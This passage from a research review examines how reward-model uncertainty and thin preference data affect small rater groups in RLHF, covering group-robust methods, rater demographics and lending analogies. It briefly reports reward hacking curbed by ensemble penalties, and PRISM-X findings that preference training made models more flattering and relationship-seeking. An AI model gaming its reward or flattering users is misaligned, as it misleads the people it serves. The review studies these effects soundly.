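| GSM8K, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| GSM8K, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| GSM8K, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

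On IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF did better for the smaller group at every share of the labels. A max-min policy trained on the true scores would have given the smaller group 0.808 and the larger group 0.848. With separate reward models and 1% of the labels from the smaller group, the smaller group fell short of these scores by 0.22 and the larger group by 0.40, even though the larger group had the other 99% of the labels. This is possible because max-min can follow a badly estimated reward function that leads to worse results for both groups.

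When the smaller group's share was 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the larger group's average score from 0.445 to 0.693. But the percentage of responses that the larger group would prefer to those of the policy trained on true scores fell from 27% to 21%.

The GSM8K results are less consistent. SharedRep-RLHF did better for the smaller group at shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, and MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues say MaxMin-RLHF achieved its lead by making results worse for the larger group. That fits the result at 20%, but at 15% the larger group also scored slightly higher under MaxMin-RLHF. Another plausible explanation is that sharing pulls the smaller group's reward model towards the larger group's preference for brevity. This would do less harm than noise when the smaller group has very few labels, but more harm once it has enough labels to learn from.

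The smaller group's score didn't rise steadily with its share of the labels. Under MaxMin-RLHF, it scored 0.239 with 1% of the labels and 0.137 with 5%. Under SharedRep-RLHF, its score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as its share rose from 1% to 20%. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, so they probably don't include variation between training runs. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell at what share one method starts to beat the other.

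It's also unclear whether the shared features caused the improvements. With two groups and at least two shared features, each group can have its own feature, so the model can represent any pair of reward functions that two separate linear models can. The IMDb test used two shared features and the GSM8K test used 16, so in principle both methods could have reached the same fit. The difference may come from where training started and stopped, or from whether the groups also shared the layers underneath.

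A third test used Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. The smaller group cared only about helpfulness, while the larger group put 70% of its weight on harmlessness. Mukherjee and colleagues say the group with few labels is not the worst off here, because the larger group scored lower in their trained models. With the smaller group at a 1% share, SharedRep-RLHF raised that group's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the larger group's from −0.119 to −0.329, so by their description it made the worst-off group worse off. Under the policy trained on true scores, however, the smaller group scored 0.032 and the larger group 0.442, so which group was worst off depended on the policy.

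### Did noise or pessimism lower the scores?

Mukherjee and colleagues include a pessimistic penalty in their written algorithm, but they probably didn't use it when training their models. In the appendix, they list settings for fitting the reward models and training the language models, including learning rates, batch sizes and a KL penalty weight of 0.05. They give no value for the confidence width or for the constants needed to calculate it. They vary the number of shared features but never compare training with and without the pessimistic penalty.

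MaxMin-RLHF applies no pessimism penalty, so noisier reward estimates probably caused the smaller group's IMDb score to fall from 0.673 at a 20% share to 0.590 at 1%. The experiment shows that a group with little data can do badly even without pessimism, but it doesn't show whether pessimism would have made the result better or worse.

To test how pessimism affects groups with little preference data, researchers could fit the reward models once and train several policies on them. One policy would use the point estimates, another would subtract each group's own confidence width, and a third would subtract the same penalty from every group. Researchers would need to repeat this with fresh samples of labels, because any one sample might overestimate or underestimate what the smaller group wants. They would also need to score the policies on the true rewards, which is easy with artificial groups.

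### Extra weight for small groups in image classifiers

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran a comparison of this kind on classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained each classifier to reduce the loss (a measure of prediction error) for the group where it was highest. This approach, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), applies the max-min rule to losses.

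One of the datasets, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 training photos of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the photos show waterbirds on land. A classifier that relies on the background can do well on average but fail on waterbirds on land. The task in CelebA, a dataset of 162,770 celebrity photos, is to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men.

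Group DRO alone did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which was 41.1% with or without it. A large network can fit every training photo, so every group has almost no training loss and the method has almost no differences between groups to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, a penalty on large network weights that prevents a perfect fit. With group DRO, this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% on CelebA and from 76.9% to 84.6% on Waterbirds. But on Waterbirds, accuracy was still 15.4 points lower on test photos than on training photos for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest.

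They corrected for this by adding an amount to each group's training loss that depends on its number of examples $n_g$:

$$\text{adjusted loss}_g = \text{training loss}_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

The constant $C$ is a setting that the designer chooses by testing on held-out data.

| Strong regularisation | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 21.3% | 95.7% |
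| Waterbirds, group DRO | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO with adjustment | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, group DRO with adjustment | 87.8% | 93.4% |

The adjustment cut the worst group's error rate on Waterbirds by more than a third but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, the worst group gained only 1.1 points, partly because regularisation had already made the gap between training and test accuracy more similar across groups.

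With reward as the negative of loss, adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to a group's loss subtracts the same amount from its reward. The adjustment therefore works like a lower confidence bound that applies one deduction to the whole group. Under max-min, this deduction can only move the choice towards the group's estimated preferences. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that the adjustment would have no effect if training minimised average loss, because it would only add a constant. Their results are consistent with both points.

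The algebra also shows how the adjustment can overcorrect. With $C = 2$, the health service would add 0.40 to the older patients' loss and 0.04 to the younger patients'. If training could equalise the adjusted losses, it would favour older patients until their training loss was 0.36 below the younger patients'. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on held-out photos. With $C = 4$, the smaller groups did better but the larger ones did worse.

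These results don't carry over directly to preferences. Every bird photo has a correct label, so a good enough classifier could get them all right, whereas younger and older patients may want different responses to the same question. The 56 photos also had reliable labels, while 25 choices by older patients may misrepresent what older patients want. The deduction also didn't vary between options. An experiment that deducted more for the options a small group had rarely labelled might have had the opposite result.

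Simply giving small groups more weight is less reliable than group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on equal numbers of examples from each group, worst-group accuracy was close to group DRO's on the photo datasets. But on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

Group DRO has also helped when the groups consist of people. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), one test used income data in which Black people earning over $50,000 made up about 1% of the sample. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with group DRO. A variant that also allows for uncertainty about each group's data reached 61%, but the reported spreads of about 4 and 6 points are too wide to show that the variant was better.

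### Robust training on preference labels

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The method increases the weight of groups whose choices the language model predicts worse, as measured by their loss. It also multiplies the loss on each label by $N/N_g$, the total number of labels divided by the number from that group. In the health service's data, this factor would be 101 for an older patient's label and 1.01 for a younger patient's. The larger factor compensates for how rarely older patients' labels come up in training, but it also magnifies any mistakes in them.

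Unlike Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment, this factor adds no allowance for uncertainty. It gives groups equal weight at first, and the max-min rule then adjusts those weights according to the loss. In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the robust method gave a lower worst-group loss than either ordinary DPO or weighting labels by group size. Its advantage over weighting by group size was larger when the groups had also compared different responses than when they differed only in size.

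Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on survey answers from five countries. The sample sizes were 572 for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. The robust method improved results for the worst group and narrowed the gap between groups. The second and fifth groups did worst. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Ramesh and colleagues trace the problem to the base model, which already performed poorly on those groups' answers, so a deduction based on sample size would have directed the extra weight to the wrong countries.

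This test is easier than the health service's problem in two ways. Each prompt includes the country, so the model can give different groups different answers instead of finding one for all of them. The labels also leave out disagreement within a country, because the most popular survey answer is always labeled as preferred to another answer chosen at random.

With real raters, disagreement within a group would distort the method's group weights. Suppose older patients split 60 to 40 on every pair of responses, while younger patients split 90 to 10. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.67 for older patients and 0.33 for younger ones. The method would keep raising the older patients' weight, although the model couldn't predict their choices any better. High loss can mean that the model serves a group badly, or that the group's members disagree or label inconsistently.

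### Pessimism about a single pooled reward model

Many developers fit one reward model to everyone's preferences and penalise its uncertainty without considering groups. Hahami and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues reduced reward hacking with both ensemble methods described earlier, subtracting a penalty for disagreement and taking the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but found that taking the lowest score can work worse than averaging when the reward models are few or too alike.

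The penalty can apply during sampling or training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model produces $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. A pessimistic version subtracts the penalty from each score before choosing, so it needs no further training of the language model. Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that subtracting the variance of five reward models reduces over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling and in reinforcement learning.

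DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the penalty has to enter through the training loss. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from a reward with its standard deviation $u$ subtracted and works out the policy that would maximise it. Rearranging the result gives the reward implied by any policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + u(y\mid x) + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

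The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, leaving the difference between their values of $u$, which acts as a margin in the loss. Xiong and colleagues derive the same kind of margin from their own measure of uncertainty. If a rater preferred the more uncertain response, the margin already accounts for part of that preference, so the policy has to change less to fit it.

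Suppose the reward gap in favour of a preferred response is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Ordinary DPO would make the odds of giving that response about 55 times as high as in the starting model. If the preferred response's uncertainty is 0.3 higher than the other response's, the odds would be only about 2.7 times as high. When older patients prefer an answer that rarely appears in the data, the margin would limit the change they want, even if younger patients have no objection.

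*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* instead takes the lowest implied reward from an ensemble. Before comparing the models, it shifts each one's rewards using their average over responses in the rest of the dataset. Without a shift like this, a model could have the lowest score just because its rewards had a different zero point. But when the data come from several groups, one shift per model can't set a separate zero point for each group.

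### Disagreement mistaken for ignorance

All these methods need a measure of what the developer doesn't know, which Hahami and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. More labels reduce this uncertainty but not disagreement between groups. If younger and older patients want different things, more labels will only confirm that they do.

A model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each response, as in distributional preference learning, can mix uncertainty about what raters want with disagreement among them. Raters who value a response differently will widen the distribution even if the developer knows exactly what each group wants. Hahami and colleagues cite a method by Dorka that fits such a distribution, which may have several peaks, and trains the language model on its lower end. If the peaks represent groups of people, this training guards against measurement error but also gives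 extra weight to whoever likes the response least.

Suppose the health service's model correctly estimates that 99% of its labels come from people who value a response at 1, and 1% from people who value it at 0.2. The average is 0.99, but with $\beta = 0.1$, Hahami and colleagues' effective reward is 0.66, so the small group's dislike lowers the score far more than its share of the labels would. If the small group instead valued a response at 1 and everyone else valued it at 0.5, the effective reward would be 0.501, slightly below the average of 0.505. This kind of pessimism therefore helps protect a small group from responses it dislikes, but does very little to promote responses that only it values highly.

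The approximation that assumes normally distributed errors removes most of this protection for the small group. In the first example it gives 0.96, because the variance is small when opinions split 99 to 1, even if the two opinions differ sharply. Switching from the exact formula to the approximation would therefore weaken the small group's influence, although both are meant to estimate the same quantity.

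An ordinary ensemble can fail in the opposite way, by showing little uncertainty when raters disagree. Suppose half of the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B. Given enough labels, every reward model in the ensemble will estimate a gap close to zero between A and B. Because the estimates are so similar, there is no penalty, and the result looks the same as if every rater were indifferent. In Chakraborty and colleagues' ten-to-one mix, several pooled models could likewise give similar estimates while predicting the smaller group's choices worse than chance.

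Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how confident raters are, because otherwise a choice made with 51% confidence gets the same label as one made with 99% confidence. This would help separate weak preferences from strong ones, but it would not show where groups have different strong preferences. For that, developers need to know which labels came from the same person or group. They could then check whether the spread in the estimated rewards shrinks as each group supplies more labels. Any spread that remains between groups is disagreement, and developers who penalise it are choosing whose preferences should count.

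The evidence on pooled penalties doesn't establish how they affect individual groups. Hahami and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues report reductions in over-optimisation but give no separate results for groups with little data. The usual test, which Hahami and colleagues attribute to Gao and colleagues, compares the trained reward model's scores with those of a stronger "gold" model that stands in for people's true preferences. A single gold model represents only one set of preferences, so the test would record an improvement even if one group gained and another lost.

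The closest result reported by group comes from classifiers. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* tested standard robust optimisation, which guards against the worst plausible change in the data as a whole without separating the groups. Standard robust optimisation had a worst-group accuracy of 3%, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 56% for group DRO. It guards against changes in the data rather than errors in estimated rewards, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models. But it shows that a method can be cautious about a dataset as a whole and still fail one of the groups in it.

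## Surveys of who supplies preference labels, and how consistently

A developer can deduct more from the reward estimates for groups with few labels only if they know which group supplied each label. Many widely used preference datasets don't include this information, and those that do have far more raters from some groups than from others. We know less about how consistent the labels from groups with few labels are, and how often raters have compared the responses these groups prefer. These two facts determine whether a deduction would help or harm those groups.

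### Who the raters are

The first RLHF assistants learned from small, narrow groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. All lived in the United States and none was over 54. OpenAI's InstructGPT had 40 raters, and of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, none was 65 or older. For its Sparrow assistant, Google DeepMind recruited only UK residents whose first language was English. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that 81% of these raters were White and 3% were 65 or older.

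Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset to collect preferences from a wider range of people. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated responses from 21 language models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Two ratings of responses to the same prompt can be converted into a preference label. But everyone in the sample spoke English, 65% were White and 59% had a university degree. Only 43 participants had not finished secondary school. Nine of the 1,500 came from India, four from China and one from Brazil.

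*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues asked the recruiting company to match each country's generative AI users by age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the sample fell short. They report that raters over 55 struggled with the labelling software and needed help by video call, so their work was often late or incomplete. Every rater also needed some English to follow the instructions, which may have kept out less educated people in the other four countries. Even after a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, 69% of the Indian raters were men and only 4% were 55 or older.

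If every rater supplies the same number of labels, a group's standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of raters. The table compares the largest and smallest named groups, leaving out a PRISM region with one participant.

| Dataset and attribute | Largest group | Smallest group | Ratio of standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, religion | Non-religious, 762 | Sikh, 4 | 13.8 |
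| PRISM, English proficiency | Native, 886 | Basic, 7 | 11.3 |
| PRISM, ethnicity | White, 969 | Indigenous, 8 | 11.0 |
| PRISM, region of birth | United States, 338 | Middle East, 50 | 2.6 |
| PRISM, age | 25–34, 454 | 65 and over, 106 | 2.1 |
| Community Alignment, age in India | 18–34, about 882 | 55 and over, about 50 | 4.2 |
| Community Alignment, country | India, 1,192 | France, 505 | 1.5 |

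In PRISM, a lower confidence bound would deduct about 11 times as much from reward estimates for Indigenous raters as from those for White raters, which is close to the health service's ratio of 10.

These ratios treat all labels as equally informative, but two labels from one person usually tell us less about a group than two labels from different people. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons, so eight Indigenous participants would supply about 152. If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, those 152 are worth about as much as

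$$\frac{152}{1 + (19-1)\times 0.2} \approx 33$$

labels from 33 different people. The true standard error would then be about twice what a developer would get by treating the labels as independent. More labels from the same eight people would help very little, since no number of them could be worth more than 40 independent ones. In the same way, the health service's 25 labels tell it much less if they came from three older patients than if they came from 25.

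The newer datasets haven't closed these gaps. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years. Only 530 of the original 1,500 returned, giving over 67,000 further judgements. If every group returned at that rate, about three of the eight Indigenous participants would remain. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets of safety ratings with both the demographics and the geography of their raters. In one of these, 97% of raters came from a single cultural zone.

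### Datasets that don't identify raters

*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) lists five prominent datasets that don't link choices to individual raters: Safe RLHF, Helpful and Harmless, WebGPT, and the image datasets ImageReward and AVA. For Helpful and Harmless, the dataset behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant, we know the ages of the main raters as a group but can't match any label to a rater.

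If a dataset doesn't link labels to raters, a developer can't count a group's labels, and so can't calculate a standard error or lower bound for that group. Methods that infer groups from raters' choices, such as Chakraborty and colleagues', also fail, because they need to know which labels came from the same person. The developer can then penalise uncertainty only in a single pooled reward model.

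Gowaikar and colleagues call for datasets to include anonymous rater identifiers. These would be enough to measure how well a model predicts each person's choices and to estimate how correlated each person's labels are. To compute a bound for older patients, the health service would also need to record ages.

### Inconsistent labels and different preferences

Suppose 25 older patients compare the same two responses and split 15 to 10. Each patient might be close to indifferent and choose the first response 60% of the time. Or 60% of older patients might always choose the first response and 40% always choose the second. The estimate and its standard error are the same in both cases. Asking the same patients again would distinguish the cases, because about 52% would repeat their choice in the first case and all of them would in the second.

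In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten of the participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They were much less consistent about responses they had first called "slightly better" than about those they had called "much better". The researchers then dropped the slight preferences from their tests of reward models.

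The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even if nobody is careless. If a rater's repeated choices are independent, the rater will make the same choice twice about 52% of the time when the reward gap is 0.4, and 79% of the time when it is 2. A rule that excludes inconsistent raters could therefore remove a group just because its preferences are mild. Ten people are too few to show whether any group is less consistent than another.

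Some inconsistent answers may express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. The paper looks for inconsistent raters in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

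Inconsistent raters can therefore bias an estimate as well as make it noisier. If careful raters put a prompt's harm at 20 and careless ones click anywhere on the scale, the careless ones pull the average up towards 50. A group with many careless raters would then look more cautious than it is. Saakyan and colleagues found that raters' cultural zones help to predict their safety ratings in six datasets, even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Differences in care could produce some of this effect, though sincere disagreement is the more obvious explanation.

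PRISM gives more direct evidence of sincere disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people, who still disagreed about which responses were better. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. The regional rankings of models are harder to interpret. One model fell seven places when they counted only participants from Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those from Africa. But PRISM has 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, and even random samples of 100 people produced very noisy rankings.

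Raters can also be perfectly consistent and still interpret a question differently from the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question won't reveal this misunderstanding. Collecting more labels won't correct it either, but will shrink the standard error and any deduction based on it.

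Groups differ in what they prefer, but it is unclear whether groups with little data are also less consistent. For older raters, the best clue is Zhang and colleagues' account of the labelling software. If people over 55 sometimes choose the wrong response because the software is hard to use, a deduction would lower their scores for a fault in the software. Quality checks could also leave groups with little data with even less. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 raters, partly based on written explanations that had to be in English, so people with weaker English may have found the checks harder to pass.

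### Which responses raters compare

A deduction does most harm to a group when the responses it prefers also have the fewest labels, because the deduction can then reverse the group's ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the usual way of collecting labels makes this likely. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries, using 60 everyday prompts and responses chosen to represent different values. These values lie on two scales, one from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones, and the other from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

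People in every country varied widely on both scales, but the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested, all from early 2025 or before, did not. The models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, they included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time.

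Suppose older patients like answers that open with a recommendation, and such answers are as rare as the traditional responses in that test. Only about four of the 25 labels would then come from sets that included one. If each of the four compared it with the standard answer, subtracting two standard errors would lower its estimated reward by about 0.50. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. At that rate, 15 of the 25 labels would come from sets that included the kind of answer older patients like, and the deduction would fall to about 0.26.

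They also showed that training can fail because of poor coverage even when labels are plentiful. For thousands of PRISM prompts, they had GPT-4o instead of human raters choose the response that best fitted a given value. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these choices and measured how often its responses were more traditional than the original model's.

| Source of the responses | Trained model more traditional |
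|---|---|
| One model, sampled in the usual way | 49% |
| 21 models, as in PRISM | 56% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% |

The prompts and the judge were the same each time, so the improvement came from the responses being compared. PRISM's design adds to the problem because, after the first turn of a conversation, participants compared two responses from the model they had just rated highest. These later turns make up about 70% of all turns.

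It is less clear that the people who want these rare responses belong to groups with few raters. On Zhang and colleagues' everyday prompts, values were distributed similarly across countries, and most variation was between people in the same country. Counting labels by country would therefore not show who wants traditional answers.

Participants in the survey could also choose the default response from Llama 3.3, a Meta model, over the three selected ones, and how often they did so varied by country. The rate was 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The two countries where participants chose the default response least often are also among those with the fewest participants in PRISM, which has nine from India and one from Brazil. Worse writing in Hindi or Portuguese might explain part of the difference.

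### The 2025 audit of reward models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested whether existing reward models predict some groups' choices better than others'. They had nine open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters score the responses that PRISM's participants had rated, then checked whether each model and the participant preferred the same response in each pair. The gap for an attribute is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

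| Attribute | Average gap over nine models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 |

The largest gaps are for religion and English proficiency, which also have some of the smallest groups. Lum and colleagues showed that noise widens the apparent gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Even if a model agreed with every religious group exactly 60% of the time, the measured gap would average about 7 points, given PRISM's group sizes and about 40 independent pairs per participant. Pairs from one person are not independent, so chance could produce an even larger gap. For the nine regions with at least 50 participants, the same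 calculation gives only about 2 points, so the location gaps are better evidence of a real difference. However, the single participant from Oceania could inflate the location gaps if the audit counted that region separately.

Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of raters caused the gaps. That is plausible, but the nine models were trained on other datasets, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that real preference data usually doesn't record which group each label came from. We therefore can't check whether the groups with the lowest agreement supplied few training labels, had unusual tastes, or labelled PRISM's responses less consistently.

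In a second test, they asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Non-religious answers had an average reward of −6.33, compared with −7.08 for Muslim answers and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. Answers written as someone aged 25–34 scored −5.37, and those written as someone aged 65 or over scored −5.58. The same reward model produced all these scores, so they share a zero point, but they rate a language model's imitation of each group, which may differ from what actual members would say.

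Their method, FaRM, fine-tunes a reward model to give similar rewards to answers written for different groups, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. It cut the average gap across the nine attributes from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for another. Scores on general tests of chat, safety and reasoning fell by 3 to 11 points. Li and colleagues point out that a model that gave every response the same reward would satisfy the fairness term perfectly. If the health service trained its reward model to score recommendations and full lists of options equally, the assistant would give whichever the starting model gave more often, and older patients might gain nothing.

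### From reward gaps to what people receive

Demographic averages are a poor guide to individuals. In Saakyan and colleagues' analysis of safety ratings, raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and cultural zone accounted for about the same. An assistant that suits the average older patient may therefore suit many older patients badly. In the PRISM-X experiment, training on each person's own choices worked only slightly better than training on everyone's choices pooled, possibly because most participants had supplied few labels.

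Li and colleagues leave open whether a fairer reward model produces a fairer assistant. For instance, a reward model might often mispredict which of two poor responses older patients prefer, yet still give its highest score to the response they like best.

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test outcomes in a simpler setting. They let a sample of participants choose one of the 21 models by average rating, then measured how everyone else had rated that model. Samples of ten people were more likely than samples of 100 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly, even though the method deducted nothing for uncertainty. In the US data, models chosen by samples of 100 White participants served the whole population at least as well, on average, as models chosen by representative samples of the same size. But non-White participants were worse off, which the population average did not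 show.

A higher rating may not mean people are better off. When PRISM's participants returned for the PRISM-X experiment, they preferred models trained on PRISM's ratings to a generic one. Kirk and colleagues found that this training had also made the models more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the researchers warn that the traits may do harm over time.

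## Lending and hiring decisions made on thin data

Researchers have rarely measured what people get from an assistant trained on few labels from their group. Lenders and employers have worked with uneven data for much longer, and they have records of whom they accepted and often of whether those people repaid their loans or did well at work. In these records, people with little data fare worse even when nobody lowers their scores for uncertainty.

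### Employers and unreliable tests

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, model an employer who wants to know a worker's skill $q$ but sees only a test score $y$, which equals skill plus random error. The test's reliability, $\gamma$, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If the worker's group has an average skill of $\alpha$, and skill and error are normally distributed, the best estimate of the worker's skill is

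$$\hat q = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma\, y$$

The less reliable the test, the closer the estimate stays to the group average. A risk-neutral employer pays each worker $\hat q$. A risk-averse employer with the concave utility function $-e^{-cq}$ pays less, by an amount that depends on how much uncertainty about skill remains after the test:

$$\text{pay} = \hat q - \frac{c}{2}\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

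This is the same deduction that Hahami and colleagues' effective reward makes for normally distributed errors, with $c$ in place of $1/\beta$.

Suppose two groups both have an average skill of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The risk-averse employer has $c = 0.1$.

| Pay | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
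| Score of 70, risk-neutral employer | 66 | 60 |
| Score of 30, risk-neutral employer | 34 | 40 |
| Group average, risk-neutral employer | 50 | 50 |
| Group average, risk-averse employer | 49 | 47.5 |

A risk-neutral employer pays high scorers in the second group less than high scorers in the first, and low scorers more, but average pay is the same for both groups. A risk-averse employer pays the second group less on average. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the SAT, an American college admissions test, predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. But they doubt that such statistical theories explain much discrimination in competitive labour markets.

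Some evidence suggests that employers avoid uncertainty. Kuhnen and Oyer's *Exploration for Human Capital* found that firms were less willing to hire MBA graduates whose fit with the industry was unclear, especially if dismissing and replacing them would be expensive.

The averages are equal only because the risk-neutral employer hires everyone. If it hired only workers with an estimated skill above 60, it would hire 13% of the first group and 8% of the second, although 16% of each group are truly that skilled. If the cutoff were 40, it would hire 87% and 92%. An unreliable test therefore hurts a group when few applicants are hired and helps it when most are.

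### How noise leads to rejection of qualified applicants

Reich, in *The Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, a paper revised in or after 2023, examines groups that differ in average ability, for instance because one has had less access to well-paid jobs. The lender doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to. It predicts ability from financial data such as income and debt, and these data explain the difference between the groups. An applicant with true ability $a$, from a group with average ability $\mu$, then has an expected score of

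$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma\, a$$

where $\gamma$ is now the share of the variation in ability that the data explain. Two equally able applicants therefore have different expected scores, because uncertainty pulls each score towards a different group average. Deleting group membership from the data doesn't help, since the financial variables already reflect it.

In one of Reich's examples, the groups have average abilities of 0 and −1, the variance of ability is 2 in both, and applicants with an ability above 0 would repay. The data explain half the variance in each group. We can calculate what share of the applicants who would repay get a loan, and what happens if better data explain 80% of the variance for the group with the lower average.

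| Lender's cutoff | Higher group | Lower group | Lower group, better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−1) | 97% | 88% | 98% |
| Strict (+1) | 29% | 9% | 23% |

Reich also proves a result that doesn't assume normal distributions. Qualified members of the lower group will face more rejections than qualified members of the higher group unless the lower group makes up a larger share of approved applicants than of qualified ones, or the lender's predictions are more accurate for the lower group. A lender can meet the first condition by lowering the cutoff for that group, and may be able to meet the second by collecting more data about its members.

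Reich uses data from a US Census Bureau survey to compare these remedies. People count as creditworthy if they paid their rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014. A basic model uses only assets, debt and income. At every cutoff, it approves a smaller share of creditworthy people with no education beyond high school than of those with more education. One remedy sets separate cutoffs so that the two groups' approval rates among creditworthy people are equal. The other adds data on the less educated group, including food security, family structure and use of social programmes.

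With separate cutoffs, a profit-maximising lender becomes stricter with the more educated group, and the two groups' approval rates meet between their original levels. With richer data, the more educated group's rate hardly changes, and the less educated group's rate rises further than it does with separate cutoffs, except when bad loans cost the lender very little. The richer data also lets the lender make more good loans and about as many bad ones, so its profit rises, not counting the cost of the data.

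The advantage of richer data depends on how the lender responds. In Reich's earlier version, *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (2021), which used payments from 2016, lowering the less educated group's cutoff often helped its creditworthy members more than richer data did, as long as the lender kept the other group's cutoff fixed. Richer data did better once the lender could adjust both cutoffs, even though the extra variables reduced the mean squared error for the less educated group only from 0.098 to 0.092. The extra variables help less when the cutoff is low, because more accurate scores are more spread out, which pushes some people below it. Both versions simulate a lender and use payment of household bills as a stand-in for loan repayment.

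### Thin credit files and mortgage approvals

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied real mortgage applications. They linked credit reports on 50 million Americans to property records and to marketing data, which they used to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Their minority group combines all racial and ethnic minorities, and their low-income group is the poorest quarter of applicants.

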